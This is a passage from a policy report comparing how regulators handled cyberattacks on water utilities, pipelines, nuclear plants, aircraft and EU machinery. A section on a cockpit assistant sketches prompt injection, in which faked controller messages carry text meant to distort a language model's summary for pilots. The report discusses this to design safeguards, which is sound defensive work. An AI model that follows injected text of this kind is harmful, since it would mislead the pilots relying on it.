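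The procedural objection was probably the stronger one. The memorandum told states what they must do, which makes it look more like a regulation than an explanation. The EPA could have proposed a regulation, but that would have taken years, and its opponents could still have made the argument about the 2018 law. The agency's chances would be worse today, after the *Loper Bright* decision.

### Aliquippa

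On 25 November 2023, about six weeks after the withdrawal, attackers took over a controller at a booster station run by the water authority of Aliquippa, a small town in western Pennsylvania. The station maintained water pressure in two nearby townships. The attackers replaced the controller's display with a message that Israeli-made equipment was a legitimate target. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water.

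The US government linked the group, which called itself CyberAv3ngers, to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The method needed little skill because the group looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. The controllers were made by the Israeli company Unitronics, and many still had the factory password, "1111". Federal agencies later counted at least 34 compromised devices in the US water sector.

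The timing doesn't support the conclusion that the lawsuit let the attackers in. Even without the suit, state inspectors would have had less than nine months to examine systems that they normally visit every three years, and most states would still have been setting up their programmes. The memorandum could have made a much larger difference by the summer of 2026, when inspectors would have finished one full round of surveys.

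### The attacks of summer 2026

The attacks of 2026 used the same basic weakness on a larger scale, after federal agencies had warned of it. On 7 April, EPA (2026) and three other agencies reported that attackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting, and sometimes disrupting, control equipment at water systems. On 22 July, the agencies added technical clues for detecting the attackers, according to the copy of the advisory published by IC3 (2026), the FBI's internet crime centre.

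Between 27 and 30 July, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and starts pumps or opens valves in response. The attackers mainly targeted two models made by Rockwell Automation. They connected to controllers exposed to the internet, changed each one's network address so that the utility's software could no longer find it, and set a password to lock the staff out. At least one victim also found changes to the controllers' programs at several sites.

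The effects depended on what each controller did. Staff lost sight of the water level if the controller only reported it, and could also lose a pump if the controller ran one. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, and low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) noted that some utilities told customers to boil their water and others had to run equipment by hand for long periods. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, attackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well. According to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026), officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. By 10 August nobody had reported a major problem with drinking water safety.

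Early counts varied widely. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026) reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone, while ten days later Willson reported at least 30 nationally, in 12 states. In late August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity aimed at more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) called this the first public federal figure for the wave. The headline refers to utilities, but CISA counted targeted systems, some of which may not have been disrupted.

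According to Volz, US officials believed that Iranian hackers were probably responsible, but the government had not publicly established this when the investigation began. The defences were the same whoever was attacking. The FBI and EPA advised utilities to take controllers off the public internet, set strong passwords and practise manual operation. They also advised turning the key on the front of a controller to its "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. Many of the exposed controllers had their own cellular modems, and CISA warned that contractors had sometimes installed these without recording it, so even a careful utility might not know it was exposed. The FBI and EPA added that when a contractor set up many utilities in the same way, an attacker who got into one could get into the others.

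Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that these were basic precautions people had known about for decades.

### Help for utilities, but no order

The response was mainly advice, assistance and proposals. A new centre to help small utilities stop cyberattacks opened within two weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New ‘Water Watch Center’ launched to help small utilities stop cyberattacks*). Federal and state legislators proposed new funding (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). At the end of August, the Trump administration began a six-month trial of cybersecurity and AI tools at Texas water systems and may extend it nationwide (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

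Two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill on 10 August to give the EPA the authority it had lacked in 2023. The Water Cyber Shield Act would let the agency require utilities to fix vulnerabilities it identifies, and would make large utilities undergo cybersecurity evaluations. Schiff's office told Willson that he might try to attach the bill to a larger package before the end of the year. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the relevant Senate committee, called the attacks "frightening" but argued that utilities needed more resources.

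In October an industry coalition urged CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology (Starks, 2026, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The directive would bind only federal agencies, because CISA cannot issue binding directives to utilities. The coalition hoped that private operators would copy it, and did not suggest that it would have prevented the summer's attacks. The same week, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer et al., 2026) was still calling for a federal plan, with stronger defences for large utilities and practical help for small ones.

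More than four months after the attacks began, the EPA is not known to have issued any rule or order in response. The Safe Drinking Water Act gives the agency emergency power to act against a threatened attack that may present an imminent and substantial danger to health, if state and local authorities have not dealt with the threat. That power suits a case where a particular utility is in immediate danger, but it would be a doubtful basis for telling every utility in the country to replace its modems.

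Legal power explains only part of the difference from pipelines. TSA's orders applied to about 100 pipeline operators, most of them large companies that could hire specialists. The United States has about 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers, most of them small, and some can barely pay their existing staff. Even with TSA's powers, the EPA would have had to decide what to require of a town like Braham and who would pay for it. But taking a controller off the public internet costs far less than rebuilding a network, so limited budgets are a weak reason for having no minimum standard.

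### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress also responded to Colonial with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. The act requires companies in critical sectors to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe one has happened, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties don't begin until CISA issues a regulation that defines who must report and which attacks count as serious.

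CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters wanted the rule to cover fewer companies, cost less and fit better with other reporting rules. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security disrupted the schedule further (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. No final rule is known to have appeared by early December, almost four years and nine months after the statute.

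Part of the delay is sensible, because a company may already owe reports to several regulators with different deadlines and definitions, and during an attack the same few people may have to write them all. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had given this problem a lot of attention, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). TSA had to make a similar adjustment for pipelines, but it put a 12-hour deadline into force first and extended it to 24 hours a year later.

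Because of the delay, reporting was still voluntary during the water attacks, and the first federal count came about a month after the wave began. Mandatory reporting would probably have produced a better count sooner, but with a large gap, because CISA's 2024 proposal covered only water systems serving more than 3,300 people. A city the size of Braham would not have had to report.

### The five dates

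For both sectors, the attack is the deliberate disruption of a service through the operator's computers. The first binding rule here means the first that required operators to protect their systems, as those for medical devices, cars and the grid did. This excludes the first pipeline directive and the water laws of 2002 and 2018, which mainly required operators to assess themselves. If assessment counted, pipelines would have had a binding rule three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and water systems since 2002.

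No well-known early demonstration involved a pipeline, so the table uses the Aurora video of 2007. Pipelines also rely on large machines, such as motors and compressors, that run on commands. The table counts the Colonial attack as the first disruption because it affected the public. In February 2020, CISA had already described a ransomware attack that closed an unnamed gas pipeline operation for about two days. Counting from that alert would add about 15 months to the time from disruption.

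For water systems, the first demonstration of an attack was also the first disruption. In early 2000 Vitek Boden, a former contractor in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used radio equipment to send false commands to sewage pumps, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways. If only US attacks counted, the first disruption would be the one at Aliquippa in 2023. The widely reported 2021 incident at Oldsmar, Florida, is a poor alternative because investigators could not confirm that an outsider caused it. The 2002 law required assessments that covered automated systems as well as fences and chemicals, and the EPA's advice on those assessments was the first guidance.

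No penalty under the pipeline directives is publicly known. In May 2022 the Department of Transportation's pipeline safety agency proposed to fine Colonial almost $1 million, partly for poor planning for manual operation, but under older safety rules rather than the directives. The EPA has taken more than 100 enforcement actions over missing or inadequate water assessments and emergency plans. These actions fall outside the definition for the same reason as the laws they enforce.

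| Event | Pipelines | Water systems |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | Late September 2007 | Early 2000 |
| First disruption | 7 May 2021 (13.6 years from demonstration) | Early 2000 (the same event) |
| First guidance | April 2011 (3.5 years from demonstration; 10 years before the disruption) | About 2003 (about 3 years from both) |
| First binding rule in force | 26 July 2021 (13.8 years from demonstration; 11 weeks from disruption) | Open case (more than 26 years from both) |
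| First documented enforcement | Open case (more than 19 years from demonstration; more than 5.5 years from disruption) | Open case (more than 26 years from both) |

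## Nuclear plants and aircraft

US pipeline operators had to adopt cybersecurity protections only after a cyberattack had left filling stations empty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both acted before any known cyberattack had damaged a US reactor or an airliner. A company needs the NRC's licence to run a reactor and the FAA's approval to sell an airliner design, so both agencies could demand protection in advance. These cases suggest that new rules don't always depend on a catastrophe, although the NRC did act after a catastrophe of another kind.

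### Orders after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued security advisories and orders that required nuclear plants to better protect certain computer systems. The first order came in February 2002. A second, in April 2003, added cyberattacks to the threats plants had to be ready to defeat. The commission withheld the detailed requirements for security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

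The hijackers' success made the NRC reconsider how a determined group might cause a release of radiation. A catastrophe therefore prompted the orders, although it involved neither a cyberattack nor a nuclear plant.

In January 2003, between the two orders, a worm called Slammer entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It disabled a display of important safety readings for nearly five hours, according to SecurityFocus' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). The worm spread to any computer with a vulnerable Microsoft database program and was not designed to attack nuclear plants. The infection increased data traffic on the site's network, according to the NRC (2003). Operators still had an analogue backup, and the reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of a hole in its steel lid.

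The worm got in over a data line that bypassed the plant's firewall. The NRC had warned plants about this kind of weakness in February 2002, and the company's IT staff said they had dealt with it, but nobody had told the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. As a result, an obvious route into the plant was still open 11 months after an order to improve security took effect.

The public learned of the infection from SecurityFocus in August 2003. The NRC then sent operators a notice, *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), which asked them to check whether the problem applied to their plants but did not require any action. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reported that the notice was the agency's first public acknowledgement of the incident. CBS News reported that the two monitoring systems affected were not formally classed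 as safety equipment, even though operators used them to follow temperature and pressure during accidents. A rule limited to equipment in that class would not have covered them.

### What a nuclear plant must show

The NRC issued a permanent rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009, and it took effect that May. A plant must provide "high assurance" that its computers and networks are adequately protected against attacks up to the design-basis threat, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). The design-basis threat is the commission's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The standard doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen, because the plant must plan for these attackers whether or not they are likely to appear.

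The rule covers computers used for safety, physical security and emergency response. It also covers supporting equipment that could interfere with those functions if an attacker compromised it, including some generating equipment that might otherwise have come under the grid standards. The plant must identify all these devices, protect them with several layers of defense, and be able to detect an attack, limit the damage and recover.

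eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* required each operating plant to submit a security plan and a proposed timetable by 23 November 2009. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote a template so that companies would not have to write plans from scratch, and the NRC accepted it in 2010. The template lists more than 100 protections. For each protection on each device, engineers had to apply it, substitute an equally good one, or show that the attack it guards against could not happen. The work was slow because a site can have more than a thousand of these devices.

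The NRC and the industry agreed to do the most urgent work first. By the end of 2012, plants had to take seven steps:

1. Set up a team to assess cybersecurity.
2. List the important systems and devices.
3. Install one-way links, which let data out of the most important networks but physically prevent anything from coming in.
4. Control the use of portable equipment such as USB drives and laptops.
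5. Look for signs of tampering during existing security rounds.
6. Protect the devices whose failure could contribute most directly to a release of radiation.
7. Monitor those protections.

The eighth step was full compliance, which most plants had to reach by the end of 2017. That was about eight and a half years after the rule took effect, longer than the time between the Davis-Besse disclosure and the rule. The order of the work made this delay less dangerous. A one-way link installed in 2012 would have blocked a worm like Slammer from the networks behind it, even if engineers were still assessing hundreds of less important devices.

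In June 2014 the NEI petitioned the NRC to limit the rule to equipment associated with the most serious outcomes, such as damage to the reactor core. The NRC (2021) denied the petition seven years later. The industry reasonably complained that a device with little effect on safety could require almost as much paperwork as an important one. But the NRC had already accepted simpler assessments for less important devices, which reduced the paperwork while keeping those devices under the rule. *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes the NRC's separate cybersecurity regulation for reactors licensed under a newer framework.

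Inspectors checked the first seven steps between 2013 and 2015, and began checking full compliance in 2017. The NRC rated most of the violations they found as having very low security significance. In the first round, it did not penalise plants that had tried in good faith to comply. This was sensible while both sides were still learning what the rule meant, but it makes the inspection record a poor measure of how strict the NRC would be with a careless plant. In 2019 the agency's inspector general concluded that the inspections generally gave reasonable assurance of protection, but warned of future staff shortages and said that the inspections did not yet measure performance well enough. Because the NRC withholds most details, outsiders can't tell whether plants would stop a skilled attacker.

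### A rule for one aircraft

The FAA's equivalent of type approval is a type certificate. If the general safety rules don't deal adequately with an unusual feature of a new design, the FAA can write a special condition, which is a requirement that a particular aircraft, engine or propeller must meet before the manufacturer can get its certificate.

Boeing applied for a certificate for the 787 in March 2003. The aircraft's networks had three parts, which served flight control and navigation, the airline's business, and passengers' entertainment and internet access. Earlier aircraft had no connection between the flight systems and passengers. The 787's design introduced one, and the FAA concluded that its rules and safety assessment methods did not address unauthorised access through it.

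The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) dealt with this in a single sentence, which required the design to prevent "all inadvertent or malicious changes to, and all adverse impacts upon" the other two parts from anywhere in the passengers' part. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) covered access from outside the aircraft. The FAA proposed the passenger condition in April 2007, and it took effect on 1 February 2008, before any airline flew passengers on a 787 in 2011.

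Only two organisations commented on the proposal for passenger networks. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the crew to have a way to disconnect passengers from the networks. The FAA replied that Boeing could include one, but the agency preferred not to dictate design features.

Airbus raised the more basic objection that a duty to prevent "all" changes allowed no remaining weakness, and that nobody could prove compliance over an aircraft's whole life because threats change. It argued that only complete physical separation would satisfy the text, and that this was impractical because some communication is always necessary. It proposed that manufacturers should instead identify the threats and reduce the risks. The FAA agreed that the text allowed no harmful changes, but replied that existing technology allowed resources to be shared safely. It rejected Airbus's wording as not specific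 enough.

Airbus was right that no test can prove that a system has no weaknesses, but the FAA judges compliance by evidence it has agreed to accept. GAO's audit *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026) describes the procedure. The applicant submits a risk assessment, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and decide how to address the risks. The applicant then tests a prototype under FAA-approved plans. If safety depends on something the airline must do, such as controlling who can load software, the airline also needs a network security programme, which the FAA monitors.

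### Twelve years towards a general rule

The FAA has since issued special conditions on cybersecurity for every new type of airliner and for relevant changes to older ones. It issued 68 between 2013 and 2022, according to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). By then connected networks were normal, but the FAA was still regulating them through a procedure meant for unusual features.

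In December 2014 an FAA advisory committee accepted the task of recommending a general rule, and its working group agreed on one unanimously in August 2016. Two years later Congress told the FAA to consider the recommendations. The FAA published a proposal on 21 August 2024, eight years after the working group finished.

The proposed rule would require manufacturers to identify and assess the risk of deliberate electronic interference, reduce it as far as safety requires, and give airlines instructions for maintaining the protections. It covers malware but excludes physical attacks and radio jamming. Airbus suggested a similar rule in 2007. The FAA said it would generally still expect applicants to meet the aims of the special conditions, so the new wording may change less than it appears.

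Europe turned the same recommendations into general standards much sooner. Officials from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had sat on the working group. EASA, which had also been using special conditions, proposed the standards in February 2019 and issued them on 1 July 2020, less than four years after the group reported. The standards also apply to small aeroplanes and helicopters, for which the FAA considers its existing rules adequate. The European Union has since required organisations, including airlines, to manage their information security.

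As of early December 2026, the FAA is not known to have issued its final rule. The agency had not sent one to the White House budget office by 1 June, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows security regulation. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated in mid-September, does not list one. Meanwhile, the agency has continued to issue special conditions, including one published on 1 June for Honeywell's modification of the Boeing 757-200, according to ARSA (2026), an association of aircraft repair companies.

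The FAA does not object in principle to replacing special conditions with general rules. In June 2026 it proposed doing so for several other features, such as cabin layouts and oxygen outlets (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). The cybersecurity rule may have seemed less urgent because manufacturers were already meeting nearly the same requirements one aircraft at a time.

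Congress also had to settle which agency was in charge of aircraft cybersecurity. In March 2023 the TSA ordered airports and airlines to protect their critical computer systems, and some companies thought this overlapped with the FAA's role. The TSA later clarified that its order did not cover systems that contribute to an aircraft's airworthiness. In 2024 Congress gave the FAA exclusive authority to write cybersecurity rules for aircraft, engines and propellers, according to the AIA, the US aerospace manufacturers' association.

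The same law created another advisory committee, known as the Cybersecurity ARC. Its charter, the FAA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2025), gives it 18 months from its first meeting to report and closes its meetings to the public. Its subjects include AI, and older aircraft that have no security programme because no special condition applied to them. In an interim recommendation in 2026, the committee urged the FAA to prepare for talks with foreign regulators before the final report. It warned that different national approaches could duplicate work and weaken safety.

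### Fast but uneven

The FAA used special conditions to set a binding requirement for the 787 more than three years before the aircraft entered service. A general rule would have come far too late, judging by how long the current one has taken. A new design feature that its rules did not cover was enough to justify acting, without a demonstration or an attack.

The disadvantage of writing conditions for each project, as the FAA acknowledges, is that the criteria could vary between projects and differ from those of other countries. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, has reduced the problem by publishing technical standards that let manufacturers use the same methods to satisfy different conditions. But a small company that wants to modify an old airliner still can't find its duties in the general regulations.

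A general rule would save the government little money. Each special condition takes about 170 hours of FAA work and costs the agency $13,498, so all 68 cost about $918,000 over ten years. The FAA didn't have enough information to estimate what manufacturers would save. The case for the rule therefore depends mainly on consistency and on those unmeasured savings.

Special conditions are also less transparent than a general rule. The 787's one-sentence requirement was public, but the detailed criteria for meeting it were part of Boeing's certification project. Airbus complained that the text left too much room for interpretation, and the FAA replied only that it hoped to endorse general guidance later. Sometimes the public can comment only after the decision. In 2025 the FAA issued its *Special Conditions* for modified Boeing 747-400s in final form and asked for comments at the same time. Secrecy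 is justified for a particular aircraft's defences, but less so for general assessment methods, which other manufacturers could use to make their own aircraft safer.

The FAA can also issue an airworthiness directive, which obliges owners of aircraft already in service to correct an unsafe condition. In February 2026 it published one requiring locks on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). The FAA had first sent it to owners and operators in 2025.

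### A cockpit assistant that reads messages

Special conditions could work well for some products that contain a language model. Suppose a manufacturer wants to install an assistant that summarises air traffic controllers' text messages for pilots. A second audit, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), found that attackers could intercept or fake such messages, for example by sending a false cancellation of a clearance. The assistant would add a weakness, because a fake message could also contain text meant to distort the summary. The FAA could treat the assistant as an unusual feature and set requirements before anyone flew with it.

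The 787's wording would be a poor model for those requirements, because engineers can show that two networks have no connection but can't test every sentence an assistant might read. The FAA could more usefully limit what the assistant can do. It might prohibit the assistant from sending commands to the flight systems, and require the original message to appear beside the summary. A misleading summary could still confuse a pilot, so the manufacturer would also have to test for that and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

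The proposed general rule might not clearly cover the assistant, because it concerns "unauthorized" electronic interactions, and hostile text can arrive through a channel that its sender is allowed to use. A special condition could remove the doubt by explicitly mentioning such text.

A special condition would still cover only one aircraft design. If five manufacturers used the same language model, the FAA might have to write five conditions, and a weakness found in one aircraft would not automatically change the requirements for the others. Regulators can also impose special conditions only on products they must approve before sale, and most products that contain language models need no such approval. Special conditions are therefore a good first response for aircraft and similar products, but a poor substitute for a rule that covers the whole class of attack.

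### The five dates

For nuclear plants, the attack is malware or an intruder disrupting a plant's digital systems. The Davis-Besse report of August 2003 counts as the first public demonstration because it showed that malware could disable a plant's monitoring systems. The incident does not count as a disruption because the reactor was already shut down and nobody lost any service. The table covers only power reactors, so it excludes Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

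The NRC's notice about the Slammer worm counts as the first guidance because the demonstration in this case was itself a worm. That was not so for medical devices, so the FDA's 2005 advice on worms did not count there. If guidance had to address deliberate attacks, the first would date from no later than January 2006, when the NRC revised its guide on computers in safety systems to cover intrusions and malicious code. The order of February 2002 counts as the first binding rule because it was binding and covered computers, even though its text is secret. No fine for breaking the 2009 rule is publicly known.

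For aircraft, the attack is interference with flight systems through the aircraft's networks. No public demonstration has clearly shown that this works on a certified aircraft. In 2013 the researcher Hugo Teso took over flight-management software on a simulator, but the FAA said the method would not work on certified equipment. In 2017 a Department of Homeland Security official said that a team had remotely broken into a parked Boeing 757, but the details remained classified. The special conditions for the 787 came before both events. GAO's July audit found no reports of a successful cyberattack on the electronic systems that control and operate an aircraft. Fake satellite navigation signals have disrupted flights, but they are excluded here because they deceive a receiver by radio and don't go through the aircraft's networks.

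The FAA's first guidance was a 2014 policy statement on when cybersecurity requires a special condition. The Bombardier directive counts as enforcement because, like a recall, it required a repair to an inadequately protected product.

| Event | US nuclear plants | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | August 2003 | None that clearly meets the definition |
| First disruption | None documented | None documented |
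| First guidance | 2 September 2003 (about 2 weeks from demonstration) | 2014 |
| First binding rule in force | February 2002, by order (1.5 years before the demonstration); May 2009, by regulation (5.8 years after it) | Early 2008, for the 787 only; general rule issued in Europe in July 2020 and still an open case in the United States |
| First documented enforcement | Open case, unless the NRC has kept a penalty confidential (more than 23 years from demonstration) | 2025 |

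## Industrial machinery and connected products in the European Union

The FAA could set security requirements for a single aircraft because it had to approve the design. Most industrial machines need no official approval in the European Union. The manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies with a general safety law, which covers machines from chainsaws to robot cells. The EU rewrote that law to make manufacturers consider attackers. The new version applies from 20 January 2027, almost six years after the European Commission proposed it.

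### What the 2006 directive covers

The Machinery Directive of 2006, which remains in force until that date, sets broad safety aims and leaves most technical detail to standards. Control systems must withstand normal operating stresses and "external influences". They must also stay safe if hardware fails, the software contains an error or an operator makes a predictable mistake. For example, a robot must not start moving because a cable breaks.

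A hacker could count as an external influence, but engineers usually took the phrase to mean heat, damp, vibration or electrical interference. The directive also requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but limits this to readily predictable human behaviour, such as reaching round a guard to save time. On the usual reading, designers did not have to guard against sabotage, which was a matter for the police. The Commission could have announced a broader reading, as the EPA did for water inspections, but manufacturers would have had good grounds to dispute it.

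### Triton came first, but probably wasn't the cause

In August 2017, safety controllers unexpectedly shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Investigators found malware, later named Triton, that could change the controllers' programs. An attacker who disabled these controllers could create a dangerous condition with no automatic shutdown to prevent an accident.

The attackers had moved through the plant's networks, and someone had left a key on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. The attackers apparently triggered the shutdown by mistake, and nobody was hurt. Security companies described the attack publicly in December 2017. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

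There is only weak evidence that Triton, the first publicly known malware built to attack a safety system, prompted the EU's new rules. The Commission was already reviewing the directive before the attack, and its proposal of April 2021 also dealt with AI, connected devices and digital manuals. The final law refers to malicious third parties but names no attack. A law written in response to Triton would probably also have covered controllers already in use, whereas this one covers new machines. Triton may have helped supporters argue that such attacks were foreseeable, but it does not seem to have sped up the law.

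The EU's institutions reached an informal agreement on the Machinery Regulation in December 2022 and published it on 29 June 2023, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery*. Companies then had three and a half years to prepare. They gained six more days when the EU corrected its miscalculation of the dates, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

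### What the new regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires every machine to meet the safety requirements in its Annex III. One of these is "protection against corruption", meaning unwanted changes to software, data or signals, whether deliberate or accidental. It has four main parts:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
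- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on, and protect them adequately.
- The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not the person making them had permission.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Authorities can demand source code if they need it to check that a machine complies.

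Under the new text, manufacturers must account for foreseeable attacks, but they and the authorities can still disagree about which attacks are foreseeable, especially if an attacker uses a flaw that nobody had reported.

The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change as they learn. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer can't simply declare that it complies. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must examine it. Industry groups complained that the meaning of "self-evolving" was unclear, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. For example, it is debatable whether the term covers a camera system that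 learned to recognise people before it left the factory and never changes afterwards. (The EU has also moved its technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to this regulation, and the Commission must add them by August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).)

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A phrase like "adequately protected" is too general for an engineer to build from, so the Commission asks European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which translate the legal requirements into technical ones. The Commission checks each standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, although they can still show that a particular machine doesn't. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer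 that chooses another method has to justify it.

Rewriting the law disrupted this system. About 800 harmonised standards supported the old directive, and reviewers had to check around 670 of them against the new requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added a new standard for robot cells to the directive's list in September 2026, but it also repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. The robot standard needs a new listing under the regulation to keep its presumption of conformity after that date.

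The standard for protection against corruption is EN 50742 (prEN 50742 in draft). It became an approved project in December 2023, according to Genorma's *prEN 50742*. The published draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), states that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt, so manufacturers can assess the risk only by its effect on functional safety. This avoids the mistake of estimating the likelihood of attacks from past failures. Manufacturers instead consider how exposed a machine is, how capable an attacker would need to be and how much time the attacker would have, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

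The draft also states that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". This is reasonable in that a robot arm can crush someone whether a fault or an intruder moves it. But an intruder can disable several safeguards at once, so a danger the designer considered unlikely may need much stronger protection.

The assessment assigns a security level to each safety function. Level 0 suits an isolated machine and requires no special security measures. Level 1 protects against accidental or low-effort interference, level 2 against moderately capable attackers and level 3 against sophisticated ones. Manufacturers can follow the draft's own requirements or use IEC 62443, an established series of standards for industrial security.

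These protections can reduce how much a machine's network can carry. In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) tested them on a wireless network for factory sensors and safety devices. Cryptography added only about a third of a millisecond to each transmission, but it also made the messages longer. Ordinary safety checks had already reduced the number of devices that could share a radio track from eight to four, and adding security reduced it to two. The tests used a very short cycle of five milliseconds, and the loss could differ on a slower network.

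### If the standard is late

The standards bodies aimed to publish EN 50742 in October 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the final draft was still in its last vote on 5 October, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December. Even after publication, the presumption of conformity would begin only once the Commission had listed the standard.

The legal duties still start in January. For most machines, the manufacturer can still declare conformity itself, but must supply its own evidence. The delay matters more for certain higher-risk products, such as controllers that perform safety functions. Their manufacturers must use a notified body unless they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers with a certificate under the old directive can get a supplementary one that covers only security, as the European Commission explained to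 its expert group.

The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" to replace a missing standard. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a compromise text on several product laws, describes this as an exceptional fallback. Using it would be hard to justify when a standard is almost finished, and writing the specifications would also take time.

In January 2026 manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the security requirements until 11 December 2027, when the main duties under a second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, begin (CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026)). They argued that companies would otherwise have to redesign and document their machines twice. The industry estimated the extra cost for certain manufacturers at €5 million (CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the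 Machinery Regulation* (2026)).

The ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, had opposed an earlier request for postponement. It replied that the dangers of remote access were not new, and that companies unwilling to prepare since 2023 would not use extra time well. The unions were right that the old directive already required protection against an accidental remote start, but they did not address the new duty to resist attackers. A small company could reasonably want a finished standard for meeting that duty. In April the Commission said it did not foresee a delay.

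### How the Cyber Resilience Act divides the work

The Machinery Regulation concerns attacks that could make a machine dangerous. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of most products with digital elements, including baby monitors and office software, even if a flaw could not injure anyone. It excludes cars because UN Regulation No. 155 already covers their cybersecurity, as the European Commission explained in a document on vehicle security.

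Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, through a single EU platform, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The first warning is due within 24 hours. These duties also apply to products sold earlier, so authorities should learn about attacks on old machines that the Machinery Regulation does not cover.

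From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design new products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission issued guidance in July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

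### A robot cell under both laws

Suppose a company builds a cell in which a robot stacks trays of bread. The robot stops if anyone opens the gate in the fence around it. The company's engineers connect to the cell over the internet to diagnose faults. The company delivers the cell to a bakery in March 2027.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the builder starts with the known hazard that the robot could hit someone inside the fence. It then works out how an intruder on the maintenance link could cause this, perhaps by disabling the gate switch or raising the robot's speed limit. The builder could let remote engineers read fault reports but change the safety program only while someone at the cell holds a key switch. The cell must also record each change and show which version of the program is running.

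The regulation's list of higher-risk machinery does not include robot cells in general, so the builder can declare conformity itself even without EN 50742. If the builder replaced the fence with a camera system that learned during operation when to stop the robot, a notified body would have to assess that system.

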